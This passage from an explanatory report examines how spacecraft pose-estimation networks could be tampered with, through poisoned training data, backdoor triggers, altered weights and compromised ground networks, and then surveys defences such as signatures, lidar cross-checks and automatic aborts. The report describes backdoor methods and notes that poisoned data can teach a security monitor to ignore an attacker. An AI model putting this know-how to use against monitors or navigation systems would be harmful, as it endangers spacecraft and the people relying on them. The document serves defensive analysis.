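An attacker could tamper with a pose network at almost any point between the target's 3D design file and the chaser's memory, and a careful change could pass ordinary accuracy tests. Good public evidence exists for parts of this route. Intruders broke into a satellite operator's ground network in 2022, a test team replaced a camera image aboard a satellite in 2023, and researchers have hidden backdoors in networks that estimate the poses of household objects. As of December 2026, no public case appears to involve tampering with a spacecraft's learned model.

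### From the design file to the chaser's memory

The demonstrations by Thummala and colleagues started with malicious code already running beside the model. They note that the threat to a model lasts for a spacecraft's life, from design to decommissioning. Many people or organisations handle a pose network in that time, and the table lists them in order. A fingerprint here is a short number calculated from a whole file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the number.

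| Step | Who usually handles it | What tampering could do | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D design file | The target's manufacturer or owner | Make every distance wrong by the same percentage | Independent measurements of the target |
| Rendered images and their pose labels | The operator's engineers or a contractor | Teach the network a hidden response | Redrawing the target at each labelled pose |
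| Pretrained network | An outside developer, such as Meta | Supply a hidden response ready-made | Comparing fingerprints with the developer's copy, which reveals only later changes |
| Training | Engineers, perhaps on rented computers | Change the settings or the finished weights | A second team repeating the training |
| Testing | Engineers or a separate test team | Hide a fault by changing the test images or results | Test images that the training team has never held |
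| Upload | The control centre and ground stations | Send the chaser a different file | Calculating the fingerprint again on board |
| Storage | The chaser's computer and flight software | Change the weights after upload | Repeating the fingerprint check before the approach |

Every check has limits. A second training run rarely produces identical weights, so the two teams would have to compare the networks' poses, and a hidden response might not appear in any of them. A fingerprint shows only that the file on board is the one engineers tested, so it will still match if the tampering happened before those tests. Shigol and colleagues point out that radiation can also alter stored weights, so an operator has a reason to repeat the onboard check even without an attacker.

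#### A design file with the wrong scale

An error in the design file is hard to notice because the training images and the test images share it. Suppose the file makes a target 1.02 metres across when it is really 1 metre. Through the camera in the earlier examples, the real target spans 300 pixels at 10 metres. The network has learned that a target of 1.02 metres spans 300 pixels at

Z = 3,000 × 1.02 / 300 = 10.2 metres

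so it overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres, and by 60 centimetres at 30 metres. A keypoint method makes the same mistake, since its solver takes the 3D points from the same file. Overestimates are also the more dangerous kind of error.

Tests on images rendered from the altered file would show no error, and neither would tests on laboratory photographs if the workshop built its mock-up from the same file. One independent measurement of the real satellite before launch would reveal the problem. For a derelict already in orbit, the operator would need old manufacturing records or a sensor that measures range directly. An honest mistake in the file would have the same effect and is probably more likely than sabotage, which is another reason to check.

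#### Checking labels and weights

Pose labels are easier to check for spacecraft than labels in most other uses of machine learning, because engineers render the training images from known poses. A program can draw the target's outline at the labelled pose and compare it with the image. If someone has changed a distance label from 10 to 10.5 metres, for example, the outline will be 286 pixels wide, while the target in the image is 300 pixels wide. That difference is easy to detect, as long as the program and the design file are sound.

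Finished weights are much harder to inspect. Nobody can find a hidden response by reading the 840 million weights in Church and Nikolian's network. The visualisation method of Legrand and colleagues offers some help. In about 30 minutes on one graphics card, it draws the features that a network uses to find the right pose, which might reveal that the network relies on something odd. But the method searches only for images that lead to correct poses, so it would probably never draw a pattern that produces a wrong one.

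### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who poisons the training data can plant a backdoor in the network. The network then works normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in its input. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early paper on the method, starts from the older idea of a program that misbehaves only when it receives the attacker's password.

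For one position coordinate, a successful backdoor would satisfy two conditions:

f_p(x) ≈ f_c(x) for images without the trigger

f_p(x) ≈ f_c(x) + Δ for images with it

Here f_c is a clean network, f_p is the poisoned one, and Δ is an offset the attacker chooses, such as an extra half metre of distance.

Ordinary tests miss this because they average over images that do not contain the trigger. If q is the share of test images that do contain it, the average error is

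(1 − q)·e_normal + q·e_trigger

With q = 0, the backdoor does not change the score. Even if one image in 10,000 contained the trigger by chance and caused a 2-metre error, the average error would rise by only 0.2 millimetres. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) makes the same point about training accuracy, which also looks normal because the poisoned network fits its training set well, including the poisoned examples.

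Suppliers and contractors are well placed to attack the model because they already have legitimate access. Shigol and colleagues class them, along with operators, as insiders, who are one of six groups of possible attackers. These insiders could plant a backdoor or interfere with retraining.

#### Backdoors in pose networks

*6DAttack* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on pose estimation. It presents what it calls the first backdoor attack for this task. The trigger is an object, such as a toy, a banana or a computer model of a mouse. The attacker adds it to a small share of the training images and shifts those images' pose labels by a chosen offset. The paper assumes that the attacker can publish a poisoned dataset or model but has no access to the victim's training process.

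They tested PVNet, the keypoint network from the earlier transfer attacks, and two networks that output the pose directly: DenseFusion, which also uses depth measurements, and PoseDiffusion. The table shows some of the results. A pose counts as correct under the same 10% limit Zhang and colleagues used. The last two columns give results for the same test against the attacker's chosen pose.

| Network and object | Correct on clean images: 0% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned | Attacker's pose when trigger present: 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
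|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.7% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple | 71.8% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| PVNet, cracker box | 53.9% | 53.3% | 46.6% | 29.8% | 34.3% |
| PVNet, can | 54.4% | 54.0% | 18.0% | 8.4% | 15.5% |

The attacker gained a lot of control over the direct networks while barely reducing their accuracy on clean images. PVNet was much harder to steer, and poisoning 15% of the images cut its accuracy on the can from 54% to 18%, a drop any routine test would reveal. Guo and colleagues call the effect on PVNet manageable, but they use a more lenient measure, the error in the image, on which the can's score fell only from 98.7% to 94.1%.

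An attacker who only wants to spoil the estimate needs less control. In every poisoned network, including PVNet, every image with a trigger produced a pose that was off by more than 5 centimetres and more than 5°. Guo and colleagues list this failure rate as exactly 0% for every unpoisoned network. That is surprising for PVNet, which was often wrong on clean images, so some of those entries may be assumed values. PVNet was also far less accurate in this study than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where it got 85% of poses right. The results are therefore good evidence that backdoors work in pose networks, but weaker evidence about how a well-trained keypoint network would respond.

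Guo and colleagues also tried to remove a backdoor by retraining a poisoned network on clean images. The poses moved away from the one the attacker chose but were still wrong whenever the trigger appeared. So an operator who buys a finished pose network and adapts it with trusted images can't assume that this removes a backdoor. The result applies less to starting from a general vision model, as Church and Nikolian did, because such a model does not output a pose until the operator trains it to.

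Nobody appears to have published a backdoor test on a spacecraft pose network. The target itself could carry the trigger, for instance as an unusual bracket or a patch of coloured film. A trigger that came into view halfway through the approach would make the estimate jump, and the navigation filter might reject the jump. If the trigger were visible from the first image, the filter would start from the false pose and be much less likely to reject a constant offset. A contractor who rendered the synthetic images in SPEED+ could easily include about 3,000 poisoned ones, which is five per cent of the set. The outline check described above should find them if their labels are wrong by much.

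#### Finding a trigger in a spacecraft model

An operator who receives only the finished weights has no training images to check. ESA's 2025 *Trojan Horse Hunt* competition set this problem for networks that forecast telemetry, the status data a spacecraft sends down. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* that the poisoned data may be unavailable because a subcontractor trained the model or because it was trained aboard the spacecraft.

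The organisers began with a clean network of 12.7 million parameters, of a type ESA's operations centre is considering for real use. They made 45 poisoned copies, each with its own trigger, by retraining the network on a small part of 14 years of real telemetry. Only one-thirtieth of the original data contained triggers. Each copy repeated its trigger's shape in its forecast when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved almost exactly like the clean network. Kotowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case such a forecast could send a spacecraft into safe mode repeatedly.

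The 217 teams had to reconstruct the triggers, and were scored on their average error as a fraction of the trigger's range. A flat line of zeros scored 0.173, the organisers' own method 0.150, and the winner 0.044. Only half the teams did better than the flat line.

The winning score shows that a skilled team can recover many triggers from the weights alone. But the teams already knew that every model was suspect, how long the triggers were and how the models would react, and they had the clean network for comparison. The winner also assumed that a person had designed the triggers as simple shapes, such as steps and waves. Searching a pose network would probably be harder, because each trigger in the competition consisted of 225 numbers, while an image has tens of thousands of pixels and a trigger could appear anywhere in it. However, an engineer who only wants to know whether a backdoor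 exists does not need to reconstruct the trigger exactly.

### A ground network under attack: KA-SAT

To tamper with the upload or the stored weights, an attacker needs access to the spacecraft or to the systems that command it. The best-documented attack on a satellite operator's ground network hit the network for KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2022) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russian military intelligence.

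According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker exploited a misconfigured remote-access device to enter the network that manages the service, then sent legitimate management commands to many customers' modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' flash memory, and tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network. Skylogic, a subsidiary of Viasat's former partner Eutelsat, operated this part of the ground segment for Viasat under a transition agreement.

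Viasat found no evidence that the attack directly involved the satellite or its supporting ground infrastructure, that anyone had interfered with the supply chain, or that the attacker had used the normal process for updating modem software. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Viasat published this account in March 2022, while the investigation was continuing. The later DEF CON talk *Defending KA-SAT* describes further attacks on the network over many weeks.

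The modems could not distinguish the attacker's valid commands from routine management, and a chaser that accepts any correctly formatted command from its control centre would have the same weakness. The pose model's weights are also data in rewritable memory. However, the attacker reached mass-produced modems on a customer network, which is very different from commanding a spacecraft. In Castanon Remy and Xu's terms, the entry point was the ground segment and the impact point was the user segment. The KA-SAT attack is strong evidence that a capable state will break into satellite ground networks, but very little evidence about how easily such a state could change a file on a chaser.

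### Altered images in orbit: OPS-SAT

OPS-SAT was a small ESA satellite on which outside teams could test software too risky for normal missions. In an April 2023 exercise described in *ESA oversees in-orbit cybersecurity demonstration* (ESA, 2023), a team from the French company Thales took over functions that ESA normally keeps off limits to experimenters. The team uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a weakness, which they later used to reach the satellite's control layer. They then replaced an image taken by the onboard camera and turned the satellite away from its intended direction.

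The accounts from ESA and Thales together are good evidence that the exercise altered at least one image on board OPS-SAT in orbit. Thales's press release alone leaves some doubt, because it says that ESA set up a "satellite test bench to simulate" the takeover. But ESA reports that the team tried the software on an identical copy of the satellite on the ground, then installed it on board, and that the whole experiment took place in OPS-SAT's working memory. Thales (2023) adds that the team modified images before the satellite sent them to Earth, could mask chosen areas of the ground, and concealed its activity. ESA does not mention the masking, so the only public evidence for it is Thales's statement.

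The exercise shows that a program running on a spacecraft can replace what its camera recorded. This would break the assumption that the image reaching a pose network came from the camera. The team also changed the satellite's attitude directly, without needing to mislead a network.

Several conditions made the task easier than it would be on a real chaser. ESA says that no other satellite it operates lets outside teams run software on board. The team had inside information and a ground copy to practise on, and ESA supervised the attempt throughout. The image was meant for people on Earth, but feeding a pose network would take a steady series of false images consistent with the chaser's motion. ESA cleared the changes by resetting the working memory, but altered weights in permanent storage would survive a restart.

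One of these conditions could easily apply to a commercial rendezvous. If an operator buys vision software and runs it on the chaser, the supplier has roughly the position that the Thales team had, with a legitimate program on board next to the camera data. The harm the program could do would depend on how well the rest of the flight software isolates it.

### Rented ground stations

A satellite in low orbit passes out of range of any one antenna within minutes. Many operators therefore rent time on other companies' ground stations, often through a cloud service, instead of building their own around the world. SciTechDaily notes that satellite owners often outsource the day-to-day management of their spacecraft too, as Viasat had done with KA-SAT's ground segment.

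Renting ground stations adds people and systems that an attacker could use, including the station company's staff and computers, its connection to the control centre, and the account the operator uses to book antenna time. A stolen account could give an intruder access to an antenna that the spacecraft already communicates with regularly. Using several stations also gives the operator more hours of contact with the spacecraft, and anyone misusing the operator's access would have those hours too.

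How much harm an intruder at a rented ground station could do depends mainly on where the operator keeps the encryption keys. If the control centre encrypts and authenticates each command itself, the station relays data that it cannot read, and cannot alter without detection. An intruder there could delay or block an upload but could not substitute different model weights. If the station holds the keys, a break-in there could be as bad as one at the control centre.

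An attacker does not need to rent an antenna. In Dark Reading's *How researchers hijacked a satellite*, a researcher named Willbold says that a private station with a two-metre dish can cost as little as $10,000 and can communicate with many satellites in low orbit. Restricting access to antennas therefore gives little protection, and the spacecraft itself has to reject commands that lack the right key. No publicly known attack on a spacecraft appears to have used a rented station, so the case for treating rented stations as a risk rests on this reasoning rather than on incidents.

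### Flaws in shared space software

Many missions use the same flight and control software, so one flaw can affect several of them. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues presented *Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing*, which listed flaws they had found in widely available packages. The table gives the number of flaws at each severity level. Each flaw's public identifier begins with a year, and the last column shows that some identifiers date from before the talk.

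| Software | Purpose | Medium | High | Critical | Year in identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA core Flight System (cFS), Aquila release | Runs programs on board | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2025 |
| OpenC3 COSMOS 6.0.0 | Mission control | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2025 |
| NASA F Prime 3.4.3 | Runs programs on board | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2024 |
| NASA CryptoLib 1.3.0 | Encrypts and authenticates commands | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2024 |
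| Yamcs 5.8.6 | Mission control | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2023 |

Two of the cFS flaws are directly relevant to a pose model. OSV's *CVE-2025-25371* (2025) describes one that lets an attacker overwrite any file on the system, which would include stored weights. The entry rates it 7.5 out of 10, but that score counts only loss of confidentiality, so it probably understates the danger. The other flaw is critical and scores 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25373* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how weak permissions in the part of cFS that manages memory could let an attacker run code on the platform.

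Flaws in CryptoLib matter because the library handles encrypted commands, one of the main defences against an outsider with an antenna. Thomson (2025) reported in *The Register* that some of the flaws let a sender with no credentials crash the onboard software, and that on a badly configured spacecraft the restart could wipe the encryption keys.

#### Have developers fixed them?

Thomson and Red Hot Cyber both reported that the researchers had disclosed all the flaws responsibly and that developers had fixed them. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-12829* (2025), a database entry on the critical cFS flaw, had no information about a newer version containing a fix when it was last updated in April 2026. The entry may be incomplete, since such databases often depend on developers to report their fixes. To confirm that the flaw is fixed, an operator would have to check the code of the version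 it flies.

Researchers have continued to find flaws in cFS. CVELogic's *nasa core_flight_system CVE Vulnerabilities* lists one from 2026 in the code that checks the size of data tables before loading them. It affects 32-bit versions up to 7.0.0 and is difficult to exploit, and a fix is planned. NixOS's *NASA cFS Pickle pickle.load deserialization* describes another flaw in versions up to 7.0.0, involving pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file. This flaw requires local access and is also difficult to exploit, but a working exploit is public and the project had not responded to the report. Machine-learning engineers often save trained models as pickle files, so a supplier's model file can endanger the computer that loads it, even if the weights are sound.

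A published fix protects a spacecraft only after its operator installs it. Updating software in orbit carries risk, so an operator may reasonably delay the update, especially shortly before a rendezvous.

### What makes these attacks difficult?

Satellite security specialists do not all regard this as an urgent problem. Via Satellite's *Multi-Orbit Networks Expand the Attack Surface, But Basic Cyber Threats Remain* (2025) reports on a panel at the CyberSat conference in November 2025. The speakers agreed that newer satellite designs give attackers more targets, but said that those vulnerabilities remained largely theoretical and that the real dangers were more basic. A poisoned pose network is more exotic than most of what they discussed, and an attacker with a stolen password would usually have simpler ways to cause harm.

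Unusual designs have also helped protect spacecraft. An intruder may have to learn a custom command format, an unfamiliar processor and a mission's own procedures, and can seldom practise on a copy the way the Thales team did. This protection is weakening as operators adopt the off-the-shelf and open-source parts that Dark Reading describes. Open-source code also helps defenders, since Olchawa and colleagues could examine cFS and COSMOS only because the code is public.

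Encrypted and authenticated links are a stronger barrier, but not every spacecraft has them. For *Unencrypted Flying Objects*, McAmis, Haas and colleagues interviewed eight members of four US university satellite clubs and audited three of their codebases. All three contained flaws that an attacker on the ground could exploit. Student satellites are a poor guide to a commercial servicing mission with a much larger budget, but they show that encryption cannot be assumed. Encryption also does nothing against an intruder inside the control centre, because the operator's own equipment would encrypt the intruder's commands.

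Short contact times limit what an attacker can send. Willbold puts a typical pass over one station at about ten minutes. At an assumed upload speed of 1 megabit per second, a file of 1.7 gigabytes, the approximate size of Church and Nikolian's network, would take

1.7 × 8,000 / 1 = 13,600 seconds

or nearly 23 full passes. Operators would probably notice that much unexplained traffic. But an attacker doesn't have to replace the whole network. Changing the one constant that a direct-regression network adds to its range output takes a few bytes, which fit easily into a single pass. Slow links therefore protect well against a substituted network and hardly at all against a small edit. They give no protection against tampering before launch, when the operator loads the altered file itself.

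The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Few missions have flown a learned pose estimator, so attackers have had few targets. Companies and armed forces don't have to report the attacks they find. A good backdoor would leave little trace, and after a failed approach, investigators might blame the wrong estimate on glare or on the gap between synthetic training images and real ones.

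## What can protect a rendezvous when the model is wrong or has been tampered with?

A chaser can survive a wrong pose estimate if another source of information exposes the error, or if its path leaves enough room to recover. Signatures can stop an intruder from replacing the tested network, but they don't help if the network was already faulty when engineers approved it. Lidar is probably the best check on a camera's distance estimate, because it measures range directly. Safe trajectories and automatic aborts limit the harm when the other measures fail. ADRAS-J, a Japanese inspection satellite, aborted twice near a piece of debris in 2024 and moved away safely both times.

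| Measures | Failure they can stop | Failure they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic files and messages | An intruder replaces the weights or overwrites a pose | A model that was faulty before approval, or a misleading pattern on the target |
| Independent checks | One sensor or network gives a false distance | An error with a cause that both sources share |
| Safe paths and aborts | A wrong estimate leads to a collision | A fault that appears too close to the target, or also misleads the abort system |

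### Keeping files and messages authentic

A digital signature lets the chaser check that a file came from someone who holds a particular secret key. For a pose network, the process could work like this:

1. Engineers finish testing the network and calculate the fingerprint of its weights file.
2. A separate machine uses the secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature.
3. The control centre uploads the file and its signature.
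4. The chaser recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key, which engineers stored on board before launch.
5. The chaser accepts the file only if the signature is valid and the version number is higher than the current one.

The version number stops an attacker from resending an old, validly signed model with a known flaw. However, the SPARTA catalogue recommends keeping a validated earlier model in case the current one is poisoned. The operator therefore needs a separate, specially authorised way to restore it.

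These checks depend on the software that performs them. Secure start-up begins with a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. That program checks the next one before running it, and so on up to the flight software, which checks the weights. This would detect changes to the stored flight software at the next restart. It would miss changes made only in working memory after start-up, such as those the Thales team made aboard OPS-SAT. Checking the weights in working memory just before the approach would narrow the gap. At an assumed 200 megabytes per second, checking a 1.7-gigabyte network would take about nine seconds.

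Key management matters as much as the signatures. If the key for everyday commands can also sign a new model, an intruder in the control centre can install one. It is safer to keep the signing key on a machine with no network connection and to require two people to use the key. Separating the training computers, the command network and the office network also makes one stolen password less likely to open all three. For backups, SPARTA likewise recommends at least one copy that nobody can change or delete with the ordinary system's credentials.

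Messages between programs on board also need protection. The Aerospace Corporation's *Spoofing* (2022), another SPARTA entry, strongly recommends authentication on a spacecraft's internal data connections. Authentication could stop a rogue component from sending a false pose that appears to come from the pose-estimation network, which the standard cFS software bus does not prevent. It would not help if an intruder controlled the program that legitimately sends the pose.

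#### Why a valid signature can cover a bad model

A signature, like a fingerprint, depends only on the bits in a file, not on how the network behaves. If a contractor has poisoned some of the training images and the network still passes its accuracy tests, the engineers will sign it, and every later check of the file will succeed. SPARTA's entry on poisoned training data describes this attack, in which the poisoned model reaches the spacecraft as a routine update.

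Signing the earlier files as well, from the 3D design to the rendered images, would help engineers trace where a change came in. But a dishonest contractor can sign poisoned images too, so the operator still has to check the data and the network independently before signing.

Commands have the same weakness. Bailey and Tinney (2026), in *SpaceCOP*, point out that authentication shows who sent a command but not whether it is safe. For example, a command to fire a thruster outside the planned manoeuvre window could carry a valid signature. SpaceCOP, their on-board monitoring program for spacecraft that use cFS, checks for such behaviour. It also raises an alert if the fingerprint of a file in an important directory changes, so it would probably detect an edit to a network's stored weights.

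Spacecraft suit this kind of monitoring because they behave more predictably than office computers. But Bailey and Tinney give no detection or false-alarm rates, and say only that the program does not overwhelm the computer. The open-source version runs on the same computer as the software it monitors, so an intruder with full control of that computer could probably disable it. A closed-source version runs in a separate environment to reduce this risk.

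SpaceCOP also includes an early machine-learning component that looks for unusual commands and telemetry, but an attacker could target that component too. The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) describes how poisoned training data could teach a security monitor to treat an attacker's behaviour as normal.

### Comparing the camera with another source

An independent check does not require the operator to know why the pose is wrong. Suppose the camera puts the target at 20.0 metres and lidar puts it at 21.5 metres, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.1 metres. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

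√(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316 metres

The 1.5-metre difference is then 1.5/0.316, or about 4.7 combined standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, a gap this large would occur by chance only about twice in a million comparisons. One of the sensors is almost certainly wrong, or less accurate than its stated error.

The comparison does not show which measurement is wrong. A navigation filter that combined the two, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error, would put the target at 21.35 metres with a standard error of 0.095 metres. If the camera were right, that estimate would be off by 1.35 metres, about 14 times its standard error. To avoid a collision, the chaser should stop closing in and assume the shorter distance until a third source shows which measurement is right.

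Lidar can also limit the effect of camera errors that are too small to detect. An attack that shifts the camera's distance estimate by 0.5 metres puts it only 1.6 combined standard errors from the lidar's, a gap that would often pass as noise. But the camera has a tenth of the weight in the combined estimate, so the combined estimate moves by 5 centimetres.

#### Lidar

Renaut, Frei and Nüchter (2025), in *Deep learning on 3D point clouds for fast pose estimation*, developed a neural network that estimates pose from lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, so sunlight and shadow affect it less than they affect a camera. It returns a set of 3D points with no Earth or stars in the background. The software works in four steps:

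1. It finds the rough centre of the points, discarding the lowest and highest quarter of the values along each axis.
2. It keeps only the points inside a 4-metre cube around that centre.
3. It reduces these to 1,024 points.
4. The network estimates the position and orientation from those points.

The first step makes the rough position resistant to stray reflections. If 80% of the points are at 10 metres and 20% are stray reflections at 12 metres, an ordinary average gives 10.4 metres, while the trimmed average stays at 10.0.

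Renaut and colleagues trained the network only on simulated lidar data, then tested it on real measurements of a full-size mock-up. They report no loss of performance, whereas camera networks often do much worse on real images. They also found the method fast enough on a candidate flight computer. These results are good evidence that a learned lidar estimator can work in orbital conditions, but they did not present the work as a test against an attacker.

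A lidar like the one on MEV-1 is too heavy and needs too much power for many small satellites. A simpler laser rangefinder could not measure orientation, but it would still check distance, where errors are most dangerous.

#### Event cameras and thermal cameras

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (Jawaid, Märtens and Chin, 2025) gives typical dynamic ranges of 120 decibels for event cameras and 50 for ordinary ones. On the usual scale for image sensors, these correspond to brightness ratios of about a million to one and 300 to one. An event camera can often capture a spacecraft's structure through glare that turns an ordinary picture white.

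Jawaid and colleagues placed a glass prism in front of two cameras so that both had almost the same view. A network found keypoints in each camera's output, and RANSAC combined them into one pose. The software also checked whether the two cameras' poses agreed. The team tested this on three small satellite models under a very bright lamp, at distances of roughly a metre, and reports encouraging results. The test is useful evidence about glare, but the team did not design it to measure resistance to attack.

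Event cameras work poorly when little is moving. This is a drawback during a rendezvous because a chaser often stops relative to the target to check its measurements. If the target is not rotating either, the camera produces little data.

A thermal camera is a less certain backup than lidar. It detects heat, so a pattern made for visible light might look quite different in its images. But Renaut and colleagues group infrared cameras with ordinary ones as passive sensors that sunlight can blind and that may not be sensitive enough in the Earth's shadow.

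#### A second algorithm, or a known movement

A second algorithm can check the neural network's pose estimate using the same image, without added hardware. Traditional edge-matching software would not share a backdoor in the network's weights, so the two would probably disagree if someone triggered the backdoor. However, edge matching does poorly in orbital lighting, so many disagreements would be false alarms. A false image could also mislead both algorithms.

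Orbital motion provides another check. If the chaser moves 2 metres sideways from a target 20 metres away, the target's image should shift by

3,000 × 2 / 20 = 300 pixels

with the same focal length as in the earlier examples. The software can turn this around and work out the distance from the shift, without knowing the target's size. A 3-pixel error would put the distance off by about 20 centimetres. This could reveal a wrongly scaled design file or a false constant in the network's range output.

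The method needs an accurate record of the chaser's movement and attitude, since turning the camera by 0.06° also moves the image by about 3 pixels. It uses fuel and time, and the chaser must allow for any drift between the two orbits. An intruder who could feed the software a consistent series of false images could still defeat it.

### When one cause defeats both checks

Two sources protect each other only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each gives a dangerously wrong distance on 1% of approaches. If the failures are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of approaches. Now suppose a tenth of each source's failures have a cause that affects both. The chance that both are wrong becomes

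0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.108%

which is about 11 times higher. Making each sensor more reliable on its own would hardly reduce this figure, because most of it comes from the shared cause.

| Second source | What it would probably expose | Shared cause that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A camera network misled by paint | An intruder who alters both measurements on the software bus |
| Event camera behind the same prism | Glare that blinds the ordinary camera | A pattern on the target, or a film on the prism |
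| Second algorithm on the same image | Altered weights in the first network | A false image |
| Model of orbital motion | A sudden change that no thruster firing explains | A false starting position |

Some shared causes of error affect one source much more than the other. The wrongly scaled design file from the earlier example makes the camera overestimate a distance of 10 metres by 20 centimetres. Lidar measures the distance to the target's surface directly and uses the file only for the half metre between the surface and the target's centre, so the 2% scaling error adds only 1 centimetre. Comparing the two distances can therefore expose the mistake even though both systems used the same file.

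A check also fails if it takes its inputs from the system it checks. The Aerospace Corporation notes that a physics model driven by compromised measurements may reproduce the attacker's false picture instead of exposing it. DART's collision-avoidance system failed for a similar reason. An independent check needs its own sensor, and ideally its own computer and a separate connection to the thrusters.

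### Leaving room for a mistake

Safe trajectories, keep-out zones, hold points and ground approval can all prevent a wrong pose estimate from causing a collision. They work best if planners assume the estimate could be wrong.

A passively safe trajectory is one on which the chaser misses the target if its thrusters stop. Suppose the chaser approaches from behind along the target's circular orbit. Its extra forward speed would carry it upwards, so it needs small downward firings to stay on a straight line. If all firing stops, it rises as it closes in, and passes above the target by about

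h ≈ nd²/v

Here d is the distance at which thrust stopped, v is the closing speed, and n is the target's angular speed around the Earth, about 0.00106 radians per second at an altitude of 700 kilometres. If thrust stops at 20 metres with a closing speed of 0.1 metres per second, the chaser's centre passes about 4.2 metres above the target's.

A false distance can remove much of this margin. If the chaser is 10 metres away but its software estimates 20, it passes only about 1.1 metres above the target, barely clearing it if both are one metre across. Passive safety gives no protection if a false pose keeps the thrusters firing.

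A keep-out zone is a region around the target that the chaser may not enter until it meets set conditions. A check based only on the camera's pose estimate would fail if that estimate were wrong, so the software should use lidar or another independent measurement to decide when the chaser has reached the boundary.

At a hold point, the chaser holds its position relative to the target, which gives the software time to average many comparisons between sensors. With 25 independent comparisons, the 0.5-metre shift that earlier passed as noise would stand out at nearly eight standard errors. In practice, the camera's errors would be similar from frame to frame, so averaging would help less unless the lighting or the target's orientation changed.

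Ground approval lets people inspect the images and measurements before the chaser continues. A person might notice a strange pattern on the target that the network could not report. But an intruder in the control centre could send the approval, and false images could mislead the operators too. Operators can also give approval only while the spacecraft is in contact with a ground station, and they may be unable to react in the last few seconds of an approach.

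#### The ADRAS-J aborts

ADRAS-J, a spacecraft built by Astroscale, inspected the upper stage of a Japanese rocket. The stage, about 11 metres long and about 3 tonnes, had no equipment to help another spacecraft approach. On 19 June 2024, ADRAS-J began to fly around it from about 50 metres away, using lidar for relative navigation. About a third of the way round, its collision-avoidance system detected an attitude problem and moved the spacecraft away.

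According to Astroscale (2024), the fault-detection software checks for problems with the spacecraft or with its distance from the target. If it finds one and the distance is below a set limit, it commands an abort. The spacecraft has several types of abort manoeuvre to suit different positions and directions of travel. The company said it had identified the cause of the June problem but did not disclose it.

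JAXA (2024), the Japanese space agency, confirmed that ADRAS-J completed a fly-around on 15 and 16 July in line with its safety requirements. On 30 November, the spacecraft approached to about 15 metres and held position there until another unexpected problem with its relative attitude triggered a second abort. Astroscale (2024) was still investigating the cause in December.

These aborts are good evidence that an automatic system can protect a spacecraft near an uncooperative object, although the details come mainly from the company. Two of the nine close operations in the company's timeline ended in aborts. Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved, but an abort system does not need to tell an attack from a fault, as long as it detects that something is wrong.

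An attacker might still exploit the rule Astroscale describes. Astroscale does not say which measurements the rule uses, but if the software took the distance from a compromised sensor, a false reading above the limit could prevent an abort. A false relative position could also lead the software to choose the wrong manoeuvre.

An attacker could also do the opposite and trigger aborts on purpose. Sudden false measurements might make the chaser retreat repeatedly until it ran short of fuel. The Aerospace Corporation therefore recommends that engineers check whether an attacker could benefit from deliberately triggering each automatic response. This applies especially to safe mode, which shuts down nonessential functions. Entering safe mode may be a sensible response to an intrusion when the spacecraft is far from other objects, but a chaser closing on a target can do so safely only if its path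 already misses the target or it first moves away.

#### Why an abort can come too late

The distance needed to stop is

s = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the closing speed, t is the delay before the thrusters respond, and a is the braking acceleration. Assume a delay of 3 seconds and an acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared, which 5 newtons of thrust would give a 500-kilogram spacecraft. At 0.1 metres per second, the chaser needs 0.8 metres to stop. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs 14 metres.

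If the slower chaser brakes at an estimated distance of 1.5 metres, but the estimate is 1 metre too long, it is only 0.5 metres from the target and will hit it before stopping. A slow drift in the estimate is especially dangerous because it could take much longer than 3 seconds to detect. At close range, firing thrusters towards the target can also push or damage it with exhaust, and a robotic arm or docking mechanism may block the chaser's retreat. The independent checks therefore have to work before the final approach, while the chaser still has room to abort.

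### What does current guidance require?

As of December 2026, none of the main guidance for spacecraft appears to specify how resistant to attack a pose network must be. Most of it describes threats or general security measures and leaves each mission to decide how much protection is enough.

#### NIST and European standards

NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning defines common terms for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary and does not set a pass mark for navigation models. Thummala and colleagues criticise NIST's July 2023 introduction to cybersecurity for commercial satellites for not mentioning adversarial machine learning. An engineer would have to combine the two documents and work out how they apply to a rendezvous.

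The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) publishes Europe's main space engineering standards. Its 2024 handbook on machine learning gives advice on developing and verifying learned functions. ECSS handbooks are guidance, unlike its standards, which can become binding when a contract refers to them. A customer who wanted a pose network to withstand a particular attack would probably still have to write that requirement into the contract.

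#### The proposed EU Space Act

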